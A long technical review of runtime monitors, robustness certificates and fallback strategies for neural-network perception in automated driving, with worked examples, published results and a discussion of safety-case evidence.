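Two pictures of the same street can differ in every pixel, so comparing a new frame with the training data pixel by pixel is of little use. Most monitors instead compare features, which are the values of the neurons in one of the network's later layers. The builder runs the network on the training data once and stores a summary of the features.

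A distance-based monitor stores the average of the features and how they vary. The simplest version checks each neuron separately and raises an alarm if its value lies more than, say, three standard deviations from the average. This misses unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their values usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A frame that gives 1.5 and −1.5 looks normal on each neuron, although the pair almost never occurs in training. The Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for correlation, is 6.7 for this frame and 1.5 for a frame that gives 1.5 and 1.5.

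A range monitor stores the smallest and largest value each neuron takes in training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. Together, the ranges form a box in feature space. Unlike the distance methods, a range monitor does not assume that the values follow a normal distribution, and it never raises an alarm on a training frame. *Outside the Box* (2019) is one of two papers that independently introduced the idea at about the same time. But a single box also contains many combinations of values that never occurred in training, such as the 1.5 and −1.5 above. Later versions cluster the training features and give each cluster a smaller box. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses the boxes to calculate a distance and adds features from the convolutional layers.

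A pattern monitor records only whether each neuron is on, which usually means that its output is above zero. Four neurons might give the pattern 1011. The monitor stores every pattern from the training data and raises an alarm when a frame produces a new one. With 40 neurons there are about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and a million training frames can cover less than a millionth of them, so harmless frames may well produce new ones. Builders therefore often accept any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a few positions.

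All these monitors depend on the features the network has learned. If training never required the network to distinguish a mattress from a patch of pale asphalt, the two may produce nearly the same features, and a monitor that uses those features will detect nothing unusual.

### A monitor that allows for small changes

Range and pattern monitors can raise false alarms after a slight change in the light. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, found this problem on a laboratory race track, where a neural network planned a vehicle's path from camera images. Cheng's solution uses the interval bounds found in robustness checks, but computes them on the training frames before deployment. For each training frame, a program computes how far each monitored neuron's value could move if every input value changed by up to Δ. The monitor stores the resulting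 ranges instead of single values.

In the two-input network, a monitor built from the single training frame (0.6, 0.4) would store h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.5. With Δ = 0.1, Cheng's method stores 0 to 0.4 for h1 and 0.3 to 0.7 for h2. A new frame (0.65, 0.38) gives 0.27 and 0.53, which would trigger the ordinary monitor but not Cheng's. For on-off patterns, the program accepts both states of any neuron whose range includes the switching point.

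Cheng proves that this monitor never raises an alarm on a frame if every input value is within Δ of the corresponding value in some single training frame. This limits false alarms near the training data, whereas a robustness certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same near the current frame. A frame can be close to the training data without meeting the robustness condition, and vice versa.

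Loose bounds cause needless flags in a robustness check, but they make the monitor's stored ranges too wide, so it misses frames that it should flag. For example, the monitor accepts the frame (0.6, 0.2), which gives h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.3. But the frame's second value differs from the training frame's by 0.2, twice the allowance, and the network's answer has changed from A to B.

On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% of frames to 0.125%. At 30 frames a second, that means one every 27 seconds on average instead of one every 5 seconds. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors had no false alarms but were of little use because they hardly ever raised a warning.

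### Activity monitors on street scenes

*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) extended range monitoring to object detectors. Its monitor sets each neuron's range from that neuron's mean and standard deviation rather than from Cheng's worst-case bounds, so Cheng's guarantee does not cover it. An earlier version for classifiers had separate ranges for each class. The detector version uses one set of ranges for all frames, because a street scene contains many objects at once and a pedestrian influences only a small share of the neurons.

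Some neurons leave their range even on ordinary frames. The monitor therefore counts how many do so and compares the count with those from 100 calibration frames, with a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of ordinary frames. Hashemi and colleagues tested it on a detector trained on Cityscapes. These are the results for the better of two layers:

| Test frames | Flagged out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered Cityscapes frames | 3 |
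| Random noise, variance 0.02 | 7 |
| Random noise, variance 0.04 | 91 |
| FGSM attack, weakest setting | 65 |
| FGSM attack, middle setting | 92 |
| Frames from KITTI, another street dataset | 100 |
| Frames from A2D2, another street dataset | 100 |

The perfect score on the other datasets is of limited use because the experiment did not measure whether the detector made more mistakes on KITTI, which also shows a German city from a moving car. A monitor that flags every frame from a different camera would be unusable after a change of camera supplier, even if the detector still worked. Noise with a variance of 0.02 sharply reduced the number of objects the detector found, but the monitor flagged only 7 frames. Hashemi and colleagues consider this less critical because the detector still found large objects, but a missed small object could be a distant pedestrian.

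Later work has directly tested how well monitors detect errors. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a lidar detector had missed a road user in the corridor ahead, up to 50 metres away and 5.5 metres to either side. The network used the detector's neuron activity over four successive sweeps. On nuScenes, a large dataset of recorded drives, the detector missed a road user in this corridor in 918 of 6,019 test sweeps (15%).

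| Sweeps with a miss that the monitor flags | False alarms among the other sweeps | Flags that mark a real miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

To catch 95% of the misses, the monitor has to flag 79% of all sweeps. Using four sweeps instead of one increased the AUROC only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704. Similarity to the training data, measured as the distance to the 50 most similar error-free training sweeps, was an even weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.617. The detector's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, at 0.436, probably because sweeps with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of a high score. The monitor is fast enough to run in a vehicle, taking less than 1 millisecond on a GPU to summarize the activity and another 0.16 milliseconds on a CPU to evaluate it.

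*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared three sources of information about errors in a network that draws lane maps from camera images. A frame counted as a failure if the average error of the matched lanes exceeded half a metre.

| Information used by the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How unusual the internal features are | 0.729 |
| Internal features, with training on labelled failures | 0.780 |
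| The predicted lanes alone, with training on labelled failures | 0.825 |

Unusual features are thus an imperfect sign of error. At its chosen threshold, the best monitor of this kind flagged 15.9% of frames, which had an average lane error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest. A monitor that used only the shape, smoothness and confidence of the predicted lanes did better than either monitor that used the network's internals.

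### Comparing each frame with earlier ones

A monitor can also detect robustness failures during operation without a proof. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built one that stores every input together with the network's answer. When a new input arrives, the monitor searches the store for earlier inputs within a distance ε and raises an alarm if any of them received a different answer. It works with networks of any size or type because it uses only their inputs and answers.

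An alarm proves that a decision boundary runs between the two inputs, so neither input's robustness radius can exceed the distance between them. It does not show which answer was wrong. The absence of alarms proves nothing about inputs that have not occurred. If a network has answered "50" to a thousand similar signs, a slight change to the next one could still produce "80". A certificate rules that out for any change within ε.

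Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor on sequences of images, some altered by attacks. The share of inputs with a violation was 0.948 for a weak CIFAR-10 network and 0.196 for one of the most robust available. On ImageNet the shares were 0.767 and 0.186. The paper's table labels these figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions, because attacks on weak networks succeed far more than 1% of the time. Even networks trained to resist attacks therefore gave inconsistent answers to nearly a fifth of the inputs in these deliberately hostile tests.

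In a vehicle, the method's store of images keeps growing, and searching it takes time. On ImageNet, a tree-based search divided among 16 processor threads took 0.62 seconds per image and used 65 gigabytes of memory for 10,000 images. A camera produces that many in under six minutes. Comparing the new image with every stored one was faster, but this takes longer as the drive goes on.

The second difficulty is that similar pairs may be rare. The ImageNet test counted two images as similar if no pixel value differed by more than four grey levels. Suppose a camera on a parked car takes two pictures of the same scene, with random noise of one grey level in each value. Among 150,528 values, the largest difference is typically about six levels, so the monitor would not match the two frames. Gupta and colleagues also measured similarity with the features of a separate network. This can match frames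 despite noise or movement, but the result then depends on how well those features measure similarity.

The pair monitor can never find a conflict with a frame that a sound robustness check has certified at the same ε. For certified frames, the monitor is therefore redundant as a detector, but it can still help test the software. If two certified frames lie within ε of each other and have different answers, either the checker has a bug or, with randomized smoothing, a certificate is one of the rare false ones that the method allows.

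### Combining detectors and their false alarms

The robustness check and the out-of-distribution detector cover different cases, so a vehicle that needs both should react when either raises an alarm. Requiring both alarms would greatly reduce false alarms but leave the mattress labelled as road and the distant, ambiguous sign unflagged, because each triggers only one alarm.

If an alarm from either detector counts, and their false-alarm rates are a and b, the combined rate is at least the larger of the two and at most a + b. If the alarms are independent, it is a + b − ab. For example, a robustness check and an activity monitor that each flag 3% of correct answers would together flag between 3% and 6%, or 5.9% if independent. A builder who can tolerate 1% in total can allow each detector 0.5%, which stays within the limit however the alarms overlap. Measuring the overlap on recorded drives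 may then allow slightly more sensitive thresholds.

Dario and colleagues measured this effect with three monitors on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of its intended operation. Another compared the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image with the training data, and the last used activation ranges. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images. Expressed as shares of the wrong and correct answers, they are:

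| Monitor | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Error rate among images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activation ranges | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors' false-alarm rates add up to 47%, but their combined rate was 39%, close to the 40% expected if the alarms were independent. Together the monitors flagged 41% of all images, but excluding these lowered the error rate only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The activation ranges alone achieved most of that reduction by flagging 11% of images. On these images, the image statistics were hardly better than chance, flagging right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

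The ranking reversed on corrupted images. Under the strongest random noise, the activation ranges caught only 6% of the wrong answers, while the image statistics caught all of them by flagging every image in the test. The image statistics also flagged every image under medium blur, where the network was still right on 58%. A builder should therefore measure each detector separately on ordinary and degraded frames, since an average over both could hide the fact that a detector is useless in normal driving.

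The order of the detectors affects computing time. Dario and colleagues place the monitors that need only the input ahead of the network. A vehicle with a robustness check can do the same and skip the certificate for any frame already flagged as unfamiliar. The program should record which detector raised the alarm, because the right fallback may depend on it.

An additional detector may bring false alarms and no new information. When Advani and colleagues added the internal features to their monitor of predicted lanes, the AUROC fell from 0.825 to 0.811, a difference that could be due to chance. A builder can test a robustness radius in the same way, by training one error monitor with the radius and one without it, then comparing them on drives held out from training. The builder should resample whole drives, not single frames, to judge whether a gain is real.

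## Turning flagged frames into fallback behaviour

As a car approaches a distant pedestrian, the detector's output changes at some point from no person to a person. A frame taken near that point lies close to the decision boundary, so a check that covers the road ahead has to flag it, however tight its bounds are. The same happens when a sign becomes legible. The image may change enough between two frames to skip the region near the boundary, but a drive past thousands of objects will still produce many flagged frames. These flags are correct, but a car that braked for every one would be unusable.

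A run of flags lasts longer when the car approaches the object more slowly. Suppose the check flags a stationary pedestrian at distances between 62 and 58 metres. At 15 metres a second, the car crosses that zone in 0.27 seconds, or about three frames at 10 frames a second. If the object is another car and the gap closes at only 1 metre a second, crossing the same zone takes 4 seconds and produces 40 flags. The longest runs of flags can therefore come from the least urgent situations, so the fallback decision should also depend on where the flagged object is and how soon the vehicle could reach it. A related problem is that some monitors hand control back to the driver too often, which is why *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) separates hazardous misperceptions from benign ones.

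### Counting alarms over time

At 10 frames a second, a check that flags 3% of correct answers produces 1,080 false flags an hour. The obvious remedy is to trigger the fallback only after several flags in a row. If frames were independent, the probability of five false flags in a row would be 0.03⁵, which works out to less than one false fallback in 1,000 hours.

A shadow or a dirty lens affects many frames in succession, so frames are not independent. Suppose the overall rate is still 3%, but each flag is followed by another with probability 0.8. The 1,080 flags an hour then form about 216 runs, and 41% of them reach five flags. Counting each run as one fallback, as the table does, this gives 88 false fallbacks an hour.

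| Flags required in a row | Wait after the first flag | Distance at 30 m/s | False fallbacks per hour, independent frames | The same, correlated frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 1,048 | 216 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 3 m | 31 | 173 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 6 m | 0.9 | 138 |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 12 m | 0.0008 | 88 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 27 m | practically none | 29 |
| 57 | 5.6 s | 168 m | practically none | 0.0008 |

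With this correlation, the vehicle would have to wait for 57 flags to keep false fallbacks below one per 1,000 hours. Counting flags is not enough on its own, and a builder has to measure how long runs of flags last on recorded drives before choosing a rule.

Waiting for several flags in a row also loses real detections. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested this on a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, using a monitor that checks whether the path contradicts the reasoning. People had labelled 92 planning steps and judged 25 of them inconsistent. Acting on a single flag caught 88% of the inconsistencies with a precision of 0.58, which corresponds to 22 correct alarms and 16 false ones. Requiring two flags in a row left 15 correct alarms and 2 false ones. Requiring three left 11 correct alarms and the same 2 false ones.

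*LSRE* (2025) smoothed its alarms with hysteresis, which makes an alarm harder to switch on or off than a single threshold would. In 30 minutes of ordinary driving in CARLA, an open driving simulator, the share of frames with a false alarm fell from 8.29% to 0.98%. This share does not show how often the car would have reacted, because the remaining false-alarm frames could form one long alarm or many short ones.

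In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) test monitors that predict whether a planned path will lead to a collision. They count a run of consecutive alarms as one event, and call it false if no hazard occurs during the run or in the next three seconds. On recorded drives with four planning networks, their best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the hazardous episodes when they allowed one false event every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when they allowed one every 30 seconds. They had only 50 minutes of test driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false event an hour.

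### The price of waiting

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how dangerous a delay can be. An Uber test car struck a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, while travelling at 19 metres a second. It covered nearly 19 metres during the pause and hit the pedestrian at 17 metres a second. Braking immediately at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 metres a second over the same distance, although real brakes need time to reach full force.

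The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing the label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it failed to predict the pedestrian's path into the car's lane. A rule that counts consecutive flags can fail in the same way if every new label restarts the count. The builder should tie the count to a physical object or a stretch of road, so that it continues when the label changes.

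The rule can also allow one gap, requiring flags on at least four of five frames instead of all five. If the check flags a real problem in 80% of frames, independently, this raises the chance that five given frames meet the rule from 33% to 74%. The looser rule also raises more false alarms, about one every nine hours if 3% of frames are falsely flagged, independently.

Predicting misses early could recover some of the lost time. Yatbaz and colleagues also trained their lidar monitor to predict whether the detector would miss a road user in a later sweep. Its AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead, compared with 0.692 for the current sweep. Some of this predictive performance may only reflect misses that last for several sweeps. All three values are too low for a monitor that brakes the car on its own.

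### Steering errors that last

Ghalan and colleagues found that judging by single frames also fails in offline verification. They trained small steering networks (5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons) for a highway and an arterial road in CARLA. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on either side.

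A constant steering error Δ, in radians, turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L away from its lane at a rate of vΔ/L. The heading error grows in proportion to the time T, and the sideways offset grows with its square:

offset = v² × T² × Δ / (2L)

At 8.94 metres a second, with a wheelbase of 3.005 metres, a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees moves the car 0.668 metres sideways in 1.85 seconds, enough to leave the lane. The same error held for a single control step of 0.2 seconds moves the car sideways by 8 millimetres, and later frames can correct the heading. The tolerable error shrinks quickly with speed. At 30 metres a second, an error of 0.07 degrees is enough to leave the lane in the same time.

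Ghalan and colleagues used linear bounds to find how far fog, night or low sun, at any strength, could move the steering from its value in clear conditions. When they judged each network by its worst single frame, they rejected some that drove cleanly. No threshold could fix this, because ranking by the worst frame also put two of the cases in the wrong order. They therefore averaged the deviation along the route, so that brief errors in opposite directions cancel.

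Ghalan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network, road and condition, not counting the clear conditions used as the reference. The verdict matched the simulated drives in ten. In the other two, the bound rejected a network that stayed in its lane, because the verifier let the strength of the fog or darkness vary from place to place in the most harmful way. All six highway verdicts were correct, but the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds from highway drives, so the arterial road, where four of six verdicts were correct, is the fairer test.

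The method needs both a clear and an altered rendering of the same scene, so it cannot run unchanged in a vehicle. A runtime steering check based on it could add up the deviation that the bounds allow over the last second or two, convert the total to metres, and trigger a fallback when it approaches the room left in the lane. Averaging over a whole lap would be unsuitable because a leftward error in one bend and a rightward error in the next would cancel, even though either could take the car out of its lane.

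### Ordering the fallbacks by cost

At the first flag, the vehicle can start any fallback that does not disturb traffic, and wait until the fifth flag to start the rest.

| Fallback | Cost | Safer than the doubtful answer when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last track | Almost nothing at first, but the error grows with every frame | Earlier certified frames agree about the object, and the doubt lasts well under a second |
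| Consult another sensor | Computing time and hardware | That sensor measures the quantity in doubt and the same conditions do not impair it |
| Widen the safety distance | A slightly slower journey | The doubt concerns how close something is, and there is room to drop back |
| Slow down | Delay, and some risk from behind | The doubtful area is near the stopping distance, and following traffic can react |
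| Stop | The journey, and possibly a new hazard | Nothing else can show that the road is clear, and the place is safe to stop in |

A track is the object's position and velocity estimated from earlier frames, and it quickly becomes unreliable. If the car ahead starts braking at 7 metres per second squared, a track based on constant speed is wrong by 0.9 metres after half a second and by 14 metres after two seconds. A pedestrian who has just come into view has no track yet.

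Another sensor helps most when it works differently from the one in doubt. Lidar can confirm that a lane is empty, but a map would be more useful for checking a speed limit, because lidar cannot read the number on the sign. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the vehicle can switch from neural-network perception to a separate path of conventional, deterministic software.

Slowing down shortens the braking distance, which is proportional to the square of the speed. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 64 metres to stop from 30 metres per second but only 16 metres from 15 metres per second. At the lower speed it also captures twice as many frames per metre of road, so a doubtful object may become clear before the car has to do more than slow down.

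Xiong and colleagues tested the most drastic response by letting their monitor brake a simulated car to a standstill. Without the monitor, the planning network collided in 63.9% of runs, and with it in 23.7%. The result depended on the type of hazard:

| Hazard | Collisions without the monitor | With monitor-triggered braking |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 36.6% | 0.6% |
| Road user from the side | 70.0% | 14.8% |
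| Oncoming road user | 85.2% | 55.6% |

Stopping in the lane is poor protection against an oncoming vehicle. Every scenario in the test was dangerous, so the test did not penalise needless braking, and a program that braked in every run might also have done well.

In ordinary traffic, a fallback can itself create a hazard. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone that lands whenever its perception fails, even above trees or a road. The paper's controller plans two courses at every step. One continues the mission, and the other reaches a safe region within a fixed number of steps, using only measurements that do not depend on the neural network. The controller changes the first course only as much as needed to keep the second always available. A car built on this principle would enter a junction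 only if it could clear the junction without relying on the suspect camera.

Sinha and colleagues also calibrate their alarm on whole runs instead of single frames. Their guarantee limits the chance of a safety violation anywhere in a run, and it holds even when successive images are correlated. They tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft and a simulated quadrotor, not on cars in traffic.

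Handing control to a person is a weak fallback when only seconds remain. In the Tempe crash, the operator was supposed to intervene in emergencies but spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console. The operator looked up about one second before impact. The car gave no alert when it began to suppress braking.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Widening the safety distance need not mean adding a fixed margin. Miao, Darir and Mitra, in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, calculate the margin from the perception network's usual errors:

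1. Before deployment, they record what the network reports and what is actually there, in many kinds of weather. From these pairs they train a second model that takes a report and returns a set of possible true states.
2. While driving, a program ranks the states in that set by risk, for example by how close the car ahead might be.
3. The controller acts as if the riskiest state were the true one.

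If the network estimates a gap of 40 metres and the set of possible gaps runs from 34 to 45, the car brakes for a gap of 34. Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the set and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, but it can fail for lane position. If the car might be near either edge of the lane, steering away from the left edge is dangerous when the car is actually near the right one.

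Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With the perception networks alone, the car drove safely in the 9 clear-weather cases and failed in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and those journeys took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. They attribute the other 12 failures to true states that fell outside the predicted set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time.

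The steering controller also seems to affect how well the correction works. On the same roads and in the same weather, the correction rescued 6 of 15 cases with one controller, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. A builder should therefore test the correction with the controller that will use it.

A robustness check could provide a range of this kind for a network that estimates distance. Even when the proof fails, the check bounds the network's output for every frame in the perturbation set, and the car can act on the nearest distance within those bounds. But the range covers only the network's possible outputs, so if the network is wrong across the whole perturbation set, the true distance may lie outside the range.

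### Asking for evidence that the road is clear

In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues remove the perception network from the part of the system that has to be trusted. They argue that a conventional monitor needs sophisticated perception to ensure safety in a wide range of conditions while intervening only when necessary, and that such perception is too complex to verify. In their design, the main controller has to find evidence that its next action is safe, and a small monitor only checks that evidence. They call the evidence a certificate, but it concerns the road ahead rather than the network, which is the subject of a robustness certificate.

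To continue straight, the controller submits a selection of lidar points to the monitor. Each point shows that nothing blocked the laser beam between the sensor and the surface that reflected it. The sensor signs its readings, so faulty software cannot forge them. The monitor checks that the points cover the lane, include every scan row within it, leave no horizontal gap that is too wide, and all lie beyond the stopping distance.

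In snow, this division of work lets the controller use any algorithm to remove reflections from snowflakes. If the algorithm also removes a fallen branch by mistake, the missing reflections leave a gap and the monitor rejects the action. Chow and colleagues confirmed this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller, and took tens of milliseconds per check.

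The permitted gap was about half a degree wide, which is 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres but 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles an hour. At that distance, the check can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A narrower gap requires more points and a longer check. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

Evidence about lane markings is weaker. A second monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, correctly spaced and matched by bright edges in the camera image. The monitor took 0.18 seconds per image on a laptop, too slow to process 10 frames a second, and it rejected correct lanes when the paint was faded or queuing cars hid the lines.

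*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, extends the lidar evidence to moving objects. The controller groups the points into objects, and the monitor checks that each group is connected, moves consistently and stays outside the stopping distance. In a simulated scene based on the Tempe crash, the monitor found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking. It did not use the object's label, so changes in the label would not have affected the result. The checks do not yet account for sensor noise, and a surface seen at a sharp angle can look disconnected and cause a false alarm.

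Such evidence could settle how the car should respond to many flagged frames. For example, if the robustness check cannot confirm a camera detector's finding that the lane is empty, a valid set of lidar points lets the car continue without relying on the camera. But Chow and colleagues judge each set of points separately and leave combining them over time to future work, so one poor set could still trigger an intervention.

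### What the fallback is worth

Lorenz and colleagues describe the usefulness of the whole system with a simple formula. If the check makes the network abstain on a share a of the frames, then

u_total = (1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback,

where u_model and u_fallback are the average utilities of the network and the fallback. Suppose a sign classifier is right on 98% of frames and a map of speed limits on 90%. With 4% of frames flagged, the combination is right on 97.7%, and with 50% flagged, on 94%.

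Comparing the network and the fallback on the flagged frames alone is more useful than comparing their average accuracy, which can mislead because flagged frames are not a random sample. The network is usually less accurate on these frames, and the fallback may be too, since fog can affect both. In the digit experiment of Liu and colleagues, the network misclassified 26% of the images flagged at a threshold of 0.010, so a fallback would improve overall accuracy only if it were right on more than 74% of those same images. At a threshold of 0.016, it would have to be right on more than 94% of the flagged images.

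Accuracy is a poor measure of utility when a wrong answer can cause a crash. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −10, and slowing down 0.9 whether or not the answer is correct. Slowing down is better if more than about 0.9% of the flagged frames are errors. The builder must set these values for each situation, since slowing down is worth much less on a busy motorway than on an empty street.

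Computing time follows a similar formula, c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback, because the fallback runs in addition to the network. If the network and its check take 20 milliseconds and a slower backup network takes 200, flagging 3% of frames raises the average to 26 milliseconds. But flagged frames come in runs, and during a run every frame takes 220 milliseconds, more than twice the 100-millisecond interval between frames at 10 frames a second. A frame whose check runs out of time also has to count as flagged, which can prolong the run.

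An adversary can degrade the whole system by provoking abstention, without causing any wrong answers. Bad weather can have the same effect, so the builder should work out both formulas for a = 1 and make sure the vehicle can reach a safe place using only its fallback.

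## Judging the check as safety evidence

Once a developer has built the check and its fallback, an assessor has to decide how much they contribute to the vehicle's safety. Developers usually set out their reasoning in a safety case, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given function in a given environment. A robustness certificate can support only part of that argument, because it concerns the network's outputs, not the vehicle's behaviour.

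### The argument for an accepted frame

Suppose a car reads speed limits with a camera, and the hazard is that a slight disturbance turns a "50" into an "80" and the car speeds up. For every frame that the check accepts, a developer could argue as follows:

1. The received frame lies within ε of the undisturbed one.
2. The check has proved that the network gives the same answer to every frame within ε of the received one.
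3. The network would therefore have given the same answer to the undisturbed frame.
4. The car acts on an answer only after the check has accepted it, and otherwise uses a safe fallback.

If all four statements hold, no disturbance of size ε or less can make the car act on a different speed limit. The limit it acts on may still be wrong, so the developer also needs evidence that the network reads undisturbed signs correctly.

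Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, provide templates for arguments about systems with machine-learned parts, including one for a safety monitor. They also provide templates for "defeaters", the doubts that would undermine a claim if they proved justified. For the speed-limit argument, the main ones are:

| Assumption | Evidence that supports it | Observation that defeats it |
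|---|---|---|
| The perturbation set covers the disturbance | Measured differences between disturbed and undisturbed frames of the same scene | A disturbance in normal driving that is larger than ε or of another kind |
| The checker is sound for the network in the car | A proof about the checker's code, and failed attacks on certified frames | One altered frame within ε of a certified frame that gets a different answer |
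| The verdict arrives in time | A proven limit on running time, and a timer that flags late frames | The car acts on an answer before its verdict |
| The fallback is safe | Drives in which the check flags every frame | A fallback that causes a hazard, or a fault that disables the fallback and the network together |
| The network reads undisturbed frames correctly | Labelled frames from all driving conditions | More missed errors than the safety case allows |

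A developer can easily test the first assumption on a parked car. Averaging 100 frames of a fixed scene reduces random noise to a tenth, so the average can stand in for the undisturbed frame. The developer then measures how far each frame lies from that average. With a Euclidean radius of 0.14, sensor noise of just one grey level puts practically every frame outside the radius, which violates the assumption.

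The developer could respond by defining the undisturbed frame as the one the camera delivers, including any noise. The certificate then covers only changes made after that point, such as tampering on the way to the network. This claim is valid but much narrower than a claim of protection against sensor noise or stickers on signs.

The assumptions can also fail in combination. For each frame, the chance of an unsafe action is at most the sum of five probabilities:

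- The network misreads the undisturbed frame.
- The disturbance lies outside the perturbation set.
- The certificate is false.
- The car acts before the verdict.
- The fallback fails on a flagged frame.

This limit holds even if the failures are related. Suppose the first three probabilities are one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. They add up to about 0.11%, and false certificates account for less than a hundred-thousandth of that. Replacing a statistical certificate with an exact proof would then hardly improve safety, while a more accurate network would improve it a great deal. But one in 100 million is realistic only if the checker's code is correct.

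### Faults in a published certifier

Unlike the perception network, the checker is hand-written software, and a coding error in it is a systematic fault. Hawkins (2025) notes in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* that developers must deal with such faults under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles. The checker therefore needs to be developed as carefully as the braking software.

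Tobler and colleagues found that the code Leino and colleagues released for their one-pass Lipschitz check can issue false certificates. They trained an ordinary digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy, then rescaled its weights in a way that should not have affected the certificates. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to changes up to a Euclidean distance of 1.58, which is 14 grey levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. For 8,682 of the certified images, Tobler and colleagues found an altered image within that distance that the classifier labelled differently, so at least 86% of the certificates were false.

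This network was designed to expose the fault, so the figure is not a typical error rate. On three networks trained as Leino and colleagues intended, the released code certified at most 0.3 percentage points more images than a formally verified replacement did. The danger is greater when a network comes from an outside supplier, who could deliver a fragile network that the certifier certifies as robust.

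Tobler and colleagues describe three kinds of fault:

- **Estimates that are too low.** The certifier has to know the most that each layer can stretch a change. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny constant at each step of this calculation. In layers with very small weights, the constant was large enough to push the estimate below the true value. This fault produced the 98.42%.
- **Tied scores.** If every class has the same score, the input lies on the decision boundary and its radius is zero. The code was supposed to leave only the winning class out of the comparison, but it left out every class that shared the top score. With all classes tied, no rival remained, and the input passed at any distance.
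- **Limited numerical precision.** Computers normally round numbers to a fixed number of digits. For a network with extremely small weights, rounding reduced the Lipschitz constant to zero, as if no change to the input could affect the scores. Every answer then passed.

Measuring accuracy on ordinary test images would probably have missed all three. A better test is to attack frames that the checker has certified, since a single successful attack proves that something is wrong. A tool in the 2026 verification competition does a similar test by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the results with the bounds that the verifier computed.

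The competition also shows that developers need a rule for when a counterexample counts. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another program's proof only if it meets the original limits, without any tolerance, when a fixed reference program runs the network. A program loses 150 points for a wrong verdict and earns 10 for a right one. For a vehicle, the reference should be the processor and software used on the road, because rounding can change which side of the boundary an input falls on.

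### What a machine-checked certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The proof covers the calculation of the Lipschitz constants and the comparison made for each output. If the program certifies a set of scores at a distance ε, then any input that produces those scores keeps its class under every change of length ε or less. The program calculates with exact fractions, and when it has to shorten one, it adds an allowance for the error. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

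| Test images | Hidden neurons | Distance | Certified | Correct and certified | Wrong answers among certified images | One-off calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% | 17 minutes |
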